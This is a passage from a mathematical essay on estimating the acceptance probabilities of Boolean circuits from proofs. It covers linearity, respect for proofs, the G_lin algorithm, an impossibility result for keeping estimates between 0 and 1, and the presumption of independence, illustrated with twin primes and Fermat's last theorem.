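Whatever A and B are, exactly one of the four products equals 1, so it is easy to prove that their sum is 1. An estimator that has this proof returns 1 for the sum, but its estimates for the four products add up to 2. The discrepancy grows quickly with more bits. Ten opaque bits have 1,024 such products, and their midpoint estimates add up to 512.

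A bookmaker could exploit this without knowing anything about A or B, by selling the four tickets for 50p each, which brings in £2, and always paying out £1. This is the same kind of mistake as the three 80p tickets on the digits of π. So linearity rules out a mistake that is visible from the expressions alone, but still allows the gambler's 50p bet on one uncalculated digit.

### Sums in circuits

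A circuit is not written as a sum, so linearity needs a slightly different form for circuits. Let C[xᵢ = 0] be the circuit C with its *i*th input fixed at 0, and C[xᵢ = 1] the same circuit with that input fixed at 1. Exactly half of all inputs to C have xᵢ = 0, so p(C) is the average of the acceptance probabilities of these two smaller circuits. The circuit version of linearity requires the estimates to have the same relation, for every circuit, every input position and every Π:

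G(C | Π) = ½·(G(C[xᵢ = 0] | Π) + G(C[xᵢ = 1] | Π)).

Here G(C | Π) stands for the estimate of p(C). Christiano and colleagues say an estimator can treat p(C) as an average over all inputs, or treat each input bit as an unknown that is 1 with probability 1/2. They regard these as essentially equivalent because of linearity.

The circuit rule looks modest, but it has a strong consequence. Applying it to x₁ gives the estimate for C as an average over two circuits. Applying it to x₂ in each of those gives an average over four circuits, each with weight 1/4. After n steps every input has a fixed value, and

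G(C | Π) = (1/2^n) × (the sum of G(C[x] | Π) over all 2^n inputs x).

C[x] is the circuit with all its inputs fixed at x, so its acceptance probability is its output, C(x). The estimate for the whole circuit must therefore equal the average of the 2^n estimates for single inputs, although the estimator never has to list them.

An estimator that runs in polynomial time and satisfies linearity cannot always have G(C[x] | Π) equal C(x), unless there is a fast algorithm for #P-hard problems. This holds even though anyone can compute C(x) by going through the circuit's gates once. By linearity, the estimate for C is the average of the estimates for C[x] over all inputs x. If every one of these were correct, their average would be exactly p(C), so the estimator would return the true acceptance probability of every circuit without any arguments, which is #P-hard. Leaving 2·2 uncalculated, which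 seemed arbitrary, matters here because many trivial calculations can add up to an intractable one.

The three-input circuit from the worked example outputs the XOR of (x AND y) and (y AND z). Suppose that Π contains a proof that the circuit outputs 0 whenever y = 0, and that the estimator, having no argument about the case y = 1, uses 1/2 for it. By linearity, its estimate for the circuit is the average of 0 and 1/2, which is 1/4 and happens to be exactly right. The estimator may still return 1/2 for both (1, 1, 0), where the circuit outputs 1, and (1, 1, 1), where it outputs 0. If Π also included a run of the circuit on (1, 1, 0), the estimate for that input should become 1.

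### Proofs

The circuit version of respect for proofs covers several circuits at once. It requires a polynomial-time algorithm that takes circuits C₁, ..., Cₖ and a proof that

a₁·p(C₁) + ... + aₖ·p(Cₖ) ≤ b

for some rational numbers a₁, ..., aₖ and b, and converts the proof into an argument π. For every Π that contains π, the estimates must then obey the same inequality:

a₁·G(C₁ | Π) + ... + aₖ·G(Cₖ | Π) ≤ b.

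Both versions of the requirement allow a proof to be converted into an argument, because the two may be written in different languages. The conversion must be fast so that a short proof cannot become an argument too long to use.

The requirement is strong mainly because it holds "for every Π that contains π", which makes a proven bound permanent. Once Π contains Cole's factorisation in a suitable form, no further argument can raise the estimate for "2^67 − 1 is prime" above 0. Without that clause, an estimator could satisfy the bound when given only the proof and violate it once Π contained another argument. For example, it could use only the longest argument in Π, so that a long, weak argument would override a short proof.

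When the proof system is sound, every proven inequality holds for the true values of the quantities, so at least one set of numbers satisfies all of them. The estimator must find such a set without necessarily knowing the true values. If proofs could contradict each other, no estimator could satisfy them all, because one proof might require an estimate of at least 1 and another an estimate of at most 0 for the same quantity.

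If Π contains arguments made from a proof that p(C) ≤ 1/2 and a proof that p(C) ≥ 1/2, the estimate for C must be exactly 1/2. In the same way, a proof that p(C₁) = p(C₂) gives two inequalities, p(C₁) − p(C₂) ≤ 0 and p(C₂) − p(C₁) ≤ 0, which together force the estimates for C₁ and C₂ to be equal.

The circuits x AND (y OR z) and (x AND y) OR (x AND z) give the same output on every input. A coherent reasoner must assign them the same probability from the start, but linearity for circuits relates only circuits that come from a single circuit by fixing inputs. An estimator may therefore give the two circuits different estimates until it receives a proof that they agree. If someone rewrites a large circuit in many small steps and supplies a proof for each step, the estimates must agree for every circuit in the chain.

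### Which proof system?

Respect for proofs is not fully specified without a proof system, and Christiano and colleagues don't choose one. They want an estimator that respects as many proofs as possible. A stronger system proves more inequalities, and often has shorter proofs of the same ones, so it constrains the estimator more. The requirement is therefore better understood as a family of requirements of increasing strength. Whichever system is chosen, a true inequality has no effect on the estimate if nobody can find a proof short enough to write down.

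One proof system that Christiano and colleagues discuss is sum-of-squares, which proves that a quantity cannot be negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, X² + 2XY + Y² cannot be negative because it equals (X + Y)². They call the system powerful and flexible, and think that an estimator that respects all such proofs would be a major step forward.

Their own estimator, cumulant propagation, falls short of this. It estimates the average output of a circuit of additions and multiplications by tracking selected correlations between the gates and treating the rest as zero. According to Christiano and colleagues, it meets every requirement on their 2022 list except respect for proofs, and often gives negative estimates for squares. The midpoint estimator respects proofs, but its estimate of a sum can differ from the sum of its estimates.

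Replacing an estimate that violates a proof with the nearest permitted value can break linearity. Suppose an estimator gives 1 for X², 1 for Y² and −1.5 for XY. By linearity, its estimate for X² + 2XY + Y² is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, but this expression equals (X + Y)², which cannot be negative. Raising the estimate to 0 satisfies the proof, but it no longer equals the sum of the estimates for the terms. To meet both requirements, the estimator must change at least one of the other estimates, perhaps by raising the one for XY to −1. Christiano and colleagues also object that such truncation discards the information behind the original estimate and puts the new one at the edge of the possible range.

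To respect a proof, an estimator may therefore have to revise its estimates of quantities that the proof does not directly bound. The requirements do not determine which estimates to revise or by how much.

### Constraints that averages can break

The circuit version covers only linear inequalities, in which each probability is just multiplied by a number. This restriction makes sense if estimates are treated as averages over the cases an observer considers possible. If the observer knows from a proof that several uncertain acceptance probabilities satisfy a linear inequality, the inequality holds in each of those cases and therefore also for the averages. Estimates that violate it could not be the averages of any distribution that takes the proof into account.

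Other proven facts can rule out a value for p(C) that is still a reasonable estimate. Suppose a proof shows that p(C) is either less than 1/3 or greater than 2/3, and the observer thinks 0.1 and 0.9 are equally likely. The average, 1/2, is a reasonable estimate because the proof does not establish which side of the gap p(C) is on. If someone later proves that p(C) ≤ 1/2, the two facts together imply that p(C) is less than 1/3. A proof that combines them would force the estimate down to 1/3 or below, but the definition does not require the estimator to combine them itself.

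Requiring estimates to satisfy every proven property of a quantity would defeat the purpose of estimation. A decimal digit is provably a whole number, so this requirement would rule out an estimate of 4.5 for an unknown digit. An expression that represents a mathematical statement provably equals 0 or 1. If its estimate also had to be 0 or 1, the estimator could never express uncertainty about whether the statement is true.

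Averaging is guaranteed to preserve an inequality exactly when the region it describes is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Let u be p(C₁) and v be p(C₂). The inequality u² ≤ v describes a convex region, while v ≤ u² does not. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) satisfy both inequalities, but their average, (1/2, 1/2), satisfies only the first, since 1/4 is less than 1/2.

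One could reasonably strengthen respect for proofs to require that estimates obey all convex constraints, but the linear version already comes close. For example, the convex constraint u² ≤ v holds exactly when v ≥ 2tu − t² for every number t. Anyone can prove as many of these linear inequalities as they like and give them to the estimator one at a time, although no finite number of them implies u² ≤ v.

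The example also shows why products have no simple rule. Let C₂ run two copies of C₁ on separate inputs and output 1 when both copies do. Then, provably, p(C₂) = p(C₁)². Now suppose an observer knows that C₁ ignores its inputs and always gives the same output, but has no idea whether that output is 0 or 1. The right estimate is 1/2 for both C₁ and C₂, since C₂ outputs 1 exactly when C₁ does. An estimator that had to apply the proven equation to its own estimates would wrongly return 1/4 for C₂.

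### Proofs about every input

A single proof can cover every input to a circuit. For example, one line proves that C(x) ≥ 0 for all x, since a circuit outputs only 0 or 1. Even so, respect for proofs does not guarantee that G(C[x] | Π) ≥ 0 for every x.

This is because the general claim covers 2^n separate inequalities, one for each input. For any particular x, one can specialise the proof to x and convert the result into an argument πₓ that keeps the estimate for x at or above 0. Doing this for every input takes 2^n arguments. A polynomial-time estimator is fast only relative to the length of what it receives, and for a circuit with 300 inputs, just reading 2^300 arguments would take far too long.

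In the three-input circuit, the proof that the output is 0 whenever y = 0 covers four inputs. When converted into a constraint on the circuit C[y = 0], the proof requires the estimate for that circuit to be 0. By linearity, the estimates for the four inputs must then average 0, but they could still be 0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. Four arguments, one for each input, would bring them all to 0.

This is consistent with the rule that an estimator uses only the reasoning in Π, because applying a general claim to a particular case is a step of reasoning. But the estimator still falls short of a person who understood the one-line proof, who would apply it to any input and never return −0.3 for the output of a circuit. This is hard to fix because, although a fast algorithm can satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs, none can also keep every estimate of a probability between 0 and 1 unless P =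 PP.

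## Can a fast algorithm meet these requirements?

The fast algorithm that satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs is called G_lin. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center designed it, and they also proved the limit on keeping probability estimates between 0 and 1. G_lin generalises linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of other quantities.

### Regression on three-literal formulas

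A 3CNF formula is a list of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three literals by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. One example is

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not-x₁ or x₂ or x₄).

Such a formula is a Boolean circuit, and its acceptance probability is the fraction of assignments to the variables that make it true. Computing that fraction exactly is #P-hard, but its average over a family of similar formulas is easy to find. The family contains every formula made by keeping the variables in place and choosing whether to negate each occurrence. A formula with k clauses has 3k literals, so the family contains 2^(3k) formulas. If the negations are chosen at random, then under any fixed assignment each clause is false with probability 1/8, because all three of its literals must be false. The negations in different clauses are independent, so the average acceptance probability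 is (7/8)^k.

Someone who knows where the variables stand but not their signs can use (7/8)^k as a prior estimate. The signs then provide one feature for each variable. The feature φᵢ is the average acceptance probability of the formulas in the family that agree with the given formula on every sign of xᵢ. To compute it, set xᵢ to 1 and multiply together one factor per clause:

- 1 if the clause contains xᵢ and that literal is now true
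- 3/4 if the clause contains xᵢ and that literal is now false, since two literals with random signs remain
- 7/8 if the clause does not contain xᵢ

Then do the same with xᵢ set to 0, and average the two products.

Regression finds the weighted sum of the features that has the smallest average squared error over the family. Here every weight turns out to be 1. Different variables have separate signs, so the features are uncorrelated. Each feature is also right on average, because the formulas that share a value of φᵢ have that value as their average acceptance probability. The estimate is

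(7/8)^k + the sum over all i of (φᵢ − (7/8)^k).

Regression is like consulting a panel of experts who all start from the same prior. Each expert sees the signs of one variable and reports how far they would move the estimate, and we add up the movements.

Two small formulas show where this works and where it fails. Both have two clauses, so both start from (7/8)² = 49/64.

| | (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₄ or x₅) | (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not-x₁ or x₂ or x₄) |
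|---|---|---|
| Prior | 49/64 | 49/64 |
| Update from x₁ | +1/64 | −1/64 |
| Update from x₂ | 0 | +1/64 |
| Updates from other variables | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate | 50/64 = 25/32 | 49/64 |
| True value | 25/32 | 48/64 = 3/4 |

In the formula on the left, setting x₁ to 1 makes both clauses true. Setting it to 0 leaves each clause true with probability 3/4, so both are true with probability 9/16. The average of 1 and 9/16 is 25/32. The other variables occur only once each, so their signs make no difference and the estimate is exact.

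In the formula on the right, x₁ has opposite signs in the two clauses. Either value of x₁ makes one clause true and leaves the other with probability 3/4, which lowers the estimate by 1/64. The variable x₂ has the same sign in both clauses and raises the estimate by 1/64, so the estimate stays the same. The true acceptance probability is lower. Each clause fails on 1/8 of the assignments, so the acceptance probability is 3/4 plus the fraction of assignments on which both clauses fail. The prior puts that fraction at 1/64. Sharing x₂ alone would double it, but the opposite signs of x₁ make a joint failure impossible, so the true probability is 3/4. The two effects should multiply, giving 2 × 0 × 1/64 = 0, but regression adds them. Adding a feature for the signs of x₁ and x₂ together would correct the error.

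The method's estimate explained 78 per cent of the variance in the true acceptance probabilities of 10,000 random formulas, each with 10 variables and 5 clauses. That is a good result for features that use one variable at a time, though the formulas were small enough to solve by checking all 1,024 assignments.

Regression can also return impossible values. Take a formula with 60 variables and 40 clauses in which every variable appears in two different clauses, once plain and once negated. Each feature is 48/49 of the prior, so each variable lowers the estimate by 1/49 of the prior. The estimate is therefore (7/8)^40 × (1 − 60/49), or about −0.001. The true value is above 0, because one can always give each clause its own variable and set that variable to make the clause true. Regression minimises squared error, which is the same for estimates of −0.2 and 0.4 when the true value is 0.1.

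A more serious limitation is that regression requires each feature's average over the family and the features' correlations with each other and with the answer. These are easy to calculate for this family and these features, but usually they are hard to calculate. One could try to estimate them by the same method, but a feature may be nearly as complicated as the original circuit, it is unclear which family the feature belongs to, and the process needs a default for when no features remain.

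### How G_lin works

G_lin avoids the problem of families by accepting only proofs. Its arguments are proofs of linear inequalities between acceptance probabilities, and it discards anything else. It treats a circuit with some inputs fixed as a restriction of a base circuit, so that C[x₁ = 0] and C[x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0] are both restrictions of C. Given a circuit and a set of arguments Π, it takes four steps:

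1. Check each argument in Π, and put the inequality on a list if the proof is valid.
2. For each base circuit that appears on the list, find all of its restrictions that appear there. Add the equations that must hold between their acceptance probabilities whatever the circuit computes, such as p(C[x₁ = 0]) + p(C[x₁ = 1]) = 2p(C).
3. Find numbers that satisfy everything on the list, one for each circuit mentioned.
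4. Build a scoring rule for the base circuit of the circuit in question. The rule has one coefficient for each listed restriction, and an input's score is the sum of the coefficients of the restrictions it fits. Choose the coefficients so that the average score over each listed restriction equals the number from step 3. Return the average score over the inputs of the circuit in question.

For example, let C compute x AND y, and let Π contain proofs that p(C) = 1/4, p(C[x = 1]) = 1/2 and p(C[y = 1]) = 1/2. These facts fix the numbers in step 3. In step 4 the rule has a coefficient a that applies to every input, a coefficient b for inputs with x = 1, and a coefficient c for inputs with y = 1. They must satisfy

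a + b/2 + c/2 = 1/4,
a + b + c/2 = 1/2,
a + b/2 + c = 1/2.

The solution is a = −1/4 and b = c = 1/2, which gives these scores:

| Input (x, y) | Output of C | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1/4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/4 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3/4 |

The scores average 1/4 over all four inputs and 1/2 over the inputs with x = 1, as the proofs require. The score for a single input is also G_lin's estimate for the circuit with both bits fixed, so G_lin estimates the output on (0, 0) as −1/4. Adding a proof that C outputs 0 on (0, 0) makes all four scores correct.

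The regression on 3CNF formulas is a special case of G_lin. A circuit can read both an assignment and the signs of all the literals, and output 1 if the assignment satisfies the resulting formula. Fixing the signs restricts this circuit to one formula. If Π contains proofs that the circuit's acceptance probability is (7/8)^k and that the features have the values φᵢ, G_lin returns exactly the regression estimate.

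### Why it is fast and meets both requirements

Checking proofs is fast. The number of circuits on the list cannot exceed the length of Π, so steps 2 and 4 solve systems of linear equations of manageable size. These steps use only the fraction of inputs that fit two restrictions at once, and they can compute it without going through all 2^n inputs. The fraction is 0 if the restrictions conflict. Otherwise, it is 1/2 raised to the number of input bits fixed by at least one of the two restrictions.

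Step 3 is a linear programming problem, meaning a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. G_lin solves it with the ellipsoid method, which runs in polynomial time. The search always succeeds because the true acceptance probabilities satisfy the whole list. They satisfy the inequalities because the proofs are valid. They also satisfy the equations from step 2, which hold exactly when step 4 can find its coefficients. A least-squares fit of a scoring rule to the circuit's actual outputs provides these coefficients. The errors of the fit average to zero over every restriction that the rule uses, so the rule's average scores over those restrictions equal the true acceptance probabilities.

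G_lin respects proofs because the first three steps depend only on Π. If a proof mentions the circuits C₁, ..., Cₖ, step 3 gives them numbers that satisfy the proven inequality, and step 4 returns those same numbers whichever circuit someone asks about. Adding more arguments may change the numbers but cannot remove the inequality from the list.

Linearity holds because C, C[xᵢ = 0] and C[xᵢ = 1] have the same base circuit and therefore the same scoring rule. Half of the inputs to C have xᵢ = 0 and half have xᵢ = 1, so the average score over all inputs is the mean of the average scores for the two halves.

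With some extensions, G_lin can also handle nonlinear convex constraints. The ellipsoid method may then find only a point that comes arbitrarily close to satisfying them, so the estimates respect such proofs approximately.

### Choosing among the permitted estimates

The theorem guarantees little about the accuracy of G_lin's estimates. Proofs usually allow many possible estimates, and step 3 returns whichever one the search finds. If Π proves only that p(C) lies between 0.1 and 0.9, any number in that range meets the requirements. When no proof mentions a base circuit, its scoring rule has no coefficients and G_lin returns 0. It therefore returns 0 for both a circuit and its negation until someone supplies a proof that their acceptance probabilities sum to 1.

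A natural fix is to use the centroid, the average of all the permitted points. Requiring each listed circuit's acceptance probability to lie between 0 and 1 keeps the region finite. Calculating the centroid exactly takes too long, but sampling random points from the region approximates it efficiently. The centroid satisfies every linear inequality that all points in the region satisfy, so this version keeps G_lin's advantages and seems less arbitrary.

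However, it changes in response to information that should make no difference. Let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be three circuits with the same inputs, and suppose Π establishes only that their acceptance probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The permitted region is a cube, and the centroid gives each circuit 1/2. Let C be the circuit that outputs 1 when all three of them do. Whatever the three circuits are, p(C) is at least 0 and at most each of p(C₁), p(C₂) and p(C₃). It is also at least p(C₁) + p(C₂) + p(C₃) − 2, because C outputs 0 only when at least one of the three does. If someone adds proofs of these facts to Π, the estimate for each of the three circuits rises from 1/2 to 14/25.

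This happens because the centroid weights each combination of the three probabilities by the width of the range it allows for p(C). If all three are 0.1, p(C) can be anything from 0 to 0.1. If all three are 0.9, it can be anything from 0.7 to 0.9, a range twice as wide. High values therefore get more weight than low ones. If someone had instead described the circuit that outputs 1 when *at least one* of the three does, the same calculation would have lowered each estimate to 11/25. With only two circuits, the effect cancels out and both estimates stay at 1/2.

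Describing copies of C can make this shift larger. G_lin treats a gate-for-gate copy of a circuit as a different circuit, since only a proof can connect them. Someone could therefore describe many copies, each with the same uninformative facts. As the number of copies increases, the estimate for C₁ approaches 2/3, the value at which the range left open for p(C) is widest. A person who controls which circuits the proofs mention could move the estimate a long way without saying anything about C₁.

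This violates a property that Christiano and colleagues listed informally in 2022 as "independence of irrelevant arguments", by which an argument that has no bearing on a quantity should not change its estimate. Nobody has found a good general definition of relevance. An argument can mention a quantity without being relevant to it, as the facts about C mention C₁. In this example, we could use a stricter test and call the new facts irrelevant because they rule out no combination of values for p(C₁), p(C₂) and p(C₃). But that test would also exclude many arguments that an estimator should eventually handle, such as the density argument for primes, which rules nothing out but still matters.

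### Keeping probabilities between 0 and 1

An estimator satisfies 0-1 boundedness if 0 ≤ G(C | Π) ≤ 1 for every circuit C and every Π. This seems like a minimal requirement, but regression, G_lin and cumulant propagation all violate it. Christiano and colleagues report that cumulant propagation often gives acceptance probabilities outside this range.

The x AND y example shows how demanding the requirement is, because three facts about averages and a ban on negative estimates determine the output on every input. The proofs establish that p(C) = 1/4 and p(C[x = 1]) = 1/2, so by linearity the estimate for C[x = 0] must be 0, and the estimates for (0, 0) and (0, 1) must average 0. G_lin achieves this with −1/4 and 1/4. If negative estimates are not allowed, both must be exactly 0. The same reasoning with y = 0 makes the estimate for (1, 0) equal to 0, and the estimate for (1, 1) must then be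 1 to keep the overall average at 1/4.

The impossibility theorem applies the same reasoning to a circuit with far too many inputs to check. Suppose that an estimator G satisfies linearity, respect for proofs and 0-1 boundedness. Choose the positions of the variables in a 3CNF formula with n variables and k clauses, with three different variables in each clause. Let U be the circuit from above that reads an assignment x and a list of signs s, and outputs 1 if the formula with signs s is true under x. Give G the following facts, each with a short proof converted into an argument:

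- The acceptance probability of U is (7/8)^k.
- For each clause and each of its eight possible sign patterns, U always outputs 0 when the clause has those signs and its three variables have the values that make all three literals false.

There are 8k + 1 facts. The rest of the proof shows that the estimate for every input (x, s) must now equal U's output.

Suppose U outputs 0 on the input (x, s). This input makes some clause false, so it fits one of the restrictions in the second group of facts. The estimate for that restriction is 0 by respect for proofs. It is also the average of the estimates for all the single inputs that fit the restriction, by linearity. None of those estimates is negative, so they are all 0, including the one for (x, s).

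On an input where U outputs 1, the estimate is at most 1. So no estimate for a single input is above the true output. If any estimate were below the true output, the average estimate would be less than the average output, (7/8)^k. But linearity and the first fact require the average estimate to equal (7/8)^k, so every estimate is correct.

Fixing the signs s turns U into one particular formula. By linearity, G's estimate for this formula is the average of its estimates over all assignments x, which are all correct. The estimate is therefore the formula's true acceptance probability, and multiplying it by 2^n gives the number of satisfying assignments. The same argument works for any 3CNF formula, and writing down the 8k + 1 proofs takes little time. If G ran in polynomial time, we could therefore count satisfying assignments quickly enough to answer every majority question in PP in polynomial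 time, which would mean P = PP.

With 50 variables and 100 clauses, U has 350 input bits. Each proof in the second group fixes only six of them and so covers 2^344 inputs. The proofs constrain only averages over these sets, so G_lin can satisfy them with positive and negative errors that cancel. The estimate must also be nonnegative on every individual input, although no argument in Π is about a single input.

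The theorem also shows why, under respect for proofs, one proof of a general claim cannot constrain the estimates for every case. Suppose an estimator took the proof that acceptance probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and applied it to all circuits at once. It would then satisfy 0-1 boundedness, and if it also satisfied linearity, it could not be fast unless P = PP.

### Which requirement to give up

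Speed, linearity, respect for proofs and 0-1 boundedness conflict only when an estimator must have all four. It is easy to find an estimator that meets any three:

| Requirement given up | An estimator that meets the other three |
|---|---|
| Speed | Run the circuit on all 2^n inputs and return the true acceptance probability |
| Linearity | Find numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy the proofs for every circuit they mention, and return 1/2 for all other circuits |
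| Respect for proofs | Return 1/2 for every circuit |
| 0-1 boundedness | G_lin |

Dropping the speed requirement makes arguments unnecessary, while dropping respect for proofs leaves the estimator unable to use arguments to improve its estimates. The milder option of respecting only proofs in some weak proof system looks unpromising. The theorem uses only a short calculation of an average and the fact that a false clause makes the whole formula false. A system too weak to express these would exclude most of the reasoning an estimator is supposed to consider.

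Without 0-1 boundedness, an algorithm can give an estimate of −1/4 for an output that can only be 0 or 1. That estimate is clearly wrong, and someone who used it as a price would pay 25p to get rid of a ticket that could never cost them anything. Ratios of estimates also stop making sense. In the x AND y example, dividing estimates to find what share of the accepted inputs are (0, 0) gives −25 per cent. Raising the negative score to 0 would again break linearity, since the four scores would then average 5/16 instead of 1/4.

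However, a negative estimate is easy to notice, and a one-line proof that the output on (0, 0) is at least 0 is enough to correct it. Correcting all such errors together is hard. Unless P = PP, no fast procedure can always choose a few extra proofs that bring every estimate into range, because the argument of the theorem would again turn that procedure into a fast way of counting.

Loosening linearity is the most serious alternative. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning*, do this for a different purpose. They want a formal system, as weak as possible, in which one can prove theorems about randomised algorithms. Its basic ingredient is a function that takes a circuit C and an error tolerance δ and returns an approximate acceptance probability, which we can write as q(C, δ). Apart from an extra allowance that one can make as small as one likes,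 their axioms are:

- q(C, δ) always lies between 0 and 1.
- If C reads no inputs, q(C, δ) is exactly its output.
- The values for two tolerances δ₁ and δ₂ differ by at most δ₁ + δ₂.
- q(C, δ) differs by at most 2δ from the average of the values for the two circuits obtained by fixing C's last input at 0 and at 1.

The last axiom is the circuit version of linearity with some slack. Chen and colleagues show that a function meets these axioms exactly when it is correct on circuits without inputs and within δ of the true acceptance probability on all others. The slack doesn't build up with the number of inputs, because the axioms hold for every tolerance. Fixing n inputs one after another at tolerance δ would allow a total error of about 2nδ. At a much smaller tolerance ε, the same steps allow only about 2nε, and moving from ε back to δ adds at most δ + ε. As ε shrinks, the bound on the error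 approaches δ.

This slack makes the problem easier. Achieving exact linearity together with correct outputs on single inputs is #P-hard, but random sampling can quickly compute an approximation of this kind if the tolerance is not too small. A fast algorithm can do this without randomness if and only if prBPP = prP, which is an open question. The equation means, roughly, that fast deterministic algorithms can solve every problem that fast randomised ones can. Chen and colleagues point out that this is known to be true if certain functions require very large circuits, which they consider plausible.

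The impossibility proof works only if linearity holds exactly, because it uses the fact that non-negative numbers with an average of 0 must all be 0. If the average only has to be close to 0, the estimates can be badly wrong on a small fraction of the 2^344 inputs, which is still an enormous number of inputs.

An estimator can even respect proofs exactly. It starts from approximations within δ of the truth and uses linear programming to find the nearest numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy all the proven inequalities. The true values satisfy these inequalities and are within δ of the starting point, so the adjusted numbers are within 2δ of the truth, and linearity fails by at most 4δ. But such an estimator would get nearly all its information from sampling and almost none from Π. It could not distinguish between extremely small probabilities without a proof that separates them, and rare events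 were one of the main reasons for wanting deductive estimates.

For an estimator meant to turn arguments into numbers, 0-1 boundedness therefore seems the least harmful requirement to drop. Christiano and colleagues (2024) make much the same choice, requiring linearity and respect for proofs but not 0-1 boundedness. Yet they also say that a regression estimator for the permanent of a matrix (the determinant without its minus signs) fails a sanity check because it sometimes returns negative values when every entry is positive. The permanent of such a matrix is a sum of products of positive numbers, so if the estimator also respected proofs, a short proof that the permanent is positive would correct its estimate for any one matrix.

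## What should be assumed about quantities not known to be related?

Linearity determines the estimate of a sum but not of a product, so an estimator needs a default for products when it has no argument about how two quantities are related. Christiano and colleagues propose multiplying the two estimates, which gives 1/4 for the product of two fair bits. Under this default, called the presumption of independence, the estimator treats two quantities as uncorrelated until an argument shows how they are related. Their reason is that someone who knows nothing about the relation has no more reason to guess a positive correlation than a negative one.

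### Twin primes

A twin prime pair is a pair (x, x + 2) in which both numbers are prime, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. By the prime number theorem, a random integer up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and the same holds for the integer two above it. If we assume the two events are independent, both are prime with probability about 1/ln²N, so we expect about N/ln²N pairs up to N. This number grows without limit as N increases. If we also assume that different pairs are independent, the probability of infinitely many twin primes is 1.

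The count needs correcting, because the primality of x does tell us something about x + 2. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is odd as well, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a number of unknown parity. The prime 3 has a smaller effect in the other direction. Once we know that 3 does not divide x, the chance that 3 divides x + 2 rises from a third to a half. For each prime p, the correction is the true share of integers x for which p divides neither number, divided by the share that independence predicts:

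| Prime p | True share | Share under independence | Correction | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 | 1.37 |
| all primes | | | | 1.32 |

Together the corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. Adding up 1/ln²x over each x gives a better numerical check than using ln N throughout, because small numbers are more often prime. The uncorrected rule then predicts about 6,250 pairs below one million, and the corrected rule about 8,250. The actual number is 8,169. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that no further correction matters as N grows, but number theorists expect it to be extremely difficult to prove.

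The same reasoning applied to consecutive numbers, x and x + 1, also starts with an estimate of N/ln²N prime pairs and gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair, and the correction factor for p = 2 is 0 instead of 2.

### Chance and overlooked relations

The estimate for twin primes could be wrong by chance. Each x between 10,000 and 10,100 has roughly a 1 in 100 probability of starting a pair, so we expect about one pair in that range. If the pairs are unrelated, there is a 37 per cent chance of finding none and about a 2 per cent chance of finding four or more. There are four, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. This is a little surprising, though less so after the 30 per cent correction, and it does not suggest that the reasoning is wrong.

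The estimate could also be wrong because of a relation that nobody has noticed, as it was for consecutive numbers. Christiano and colleagues call this defeasibility, and they stress that the probabilities in such an argument measure only chance. The probability of 1 for infinitely many consecutive primes did not include the possibility that someone would notice that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. An estimate of 99.99 per cent that assumes independence therefore does not mean that only one such estimate in ten thousand will fail.

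Fermat's last theorem shows both kinds of error. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For a given a, with b at most a, exactly a of the aⁿ whole numbers from aⁿ + 1 to 2aⁿ have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, and about (2^(1/n) − 1)·a are *n*th powers. If the two properties are unrelated, the expected count of numbers with both is about (2^(1/n) − 1)/a^(n−2). The sum over all a is infinite for n = 2 and n = 3 and small for larger n, so the estimated probability that some solution exists is 1 for n = 3, 2.8 per cent for n = 4 and 0.14 per cent for n = 5.

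Further arguments change the figure for n = 4 by modest amounts. Checking that a = 6 gives no solution lowers it to 2.3 per cent. Solutions for different a are related, because multiplying a, b and c by the same number turns one solution into another, and taking this into account lowers the figure to 1.4 per cent. Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the interval, which raises it to 1.7 per cent. Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2 per cent.

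For n = 3 the default fails. It predicts about three solutions with a up to one million, but a search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. The real explanation is an identity that turns any solution into a much larger one. Every large solution arises in this way from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. An estimator given this argument would have to revise its probability that a solution exists from 1 to 0.

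Such reversals seem to be unusual. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either, but the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies found a solution in 1988, and the smallest has d = 422,481. Christiano and colleagues also sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures they could find an argument of this type that convinced them. They caution against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they can't tell how often equally convincing arguments exist for false conclusions.

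The corrections above follow a pattern that the mathematician Terence Tao described in a 2012 blog post. His basic heuristic is to treat events as independent when they have "no obvious reason to be strongly correlated". His advanced heuristic is that events with a known correlation and no other suspected one should behave as if they were independent once we condition on whatever causes the correlation. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, a post by a researcher who did a work trial at the Alignment Research Center, gives an example. A quarter of all integers are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6, so independence suggests that 1/24 are divisible by both. The true share is 1/12, because all multiples of 4 or 6 are even. Among even numbers, the shares are 1/2 and 1/3, which multiply to the correct share of 1/6. Since half of all integers are even, the overall share is 1/12.

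### Stating the default as a requirement

Christiano and colleagues turn this way of reasoning into three requirements:

- Presumption of independence: if Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)·G(Y | Π).
- Independence of irrelevant arguments: if π is irrelevant to the value of X, adding π to Π leaves G(X | Π) unchanged.
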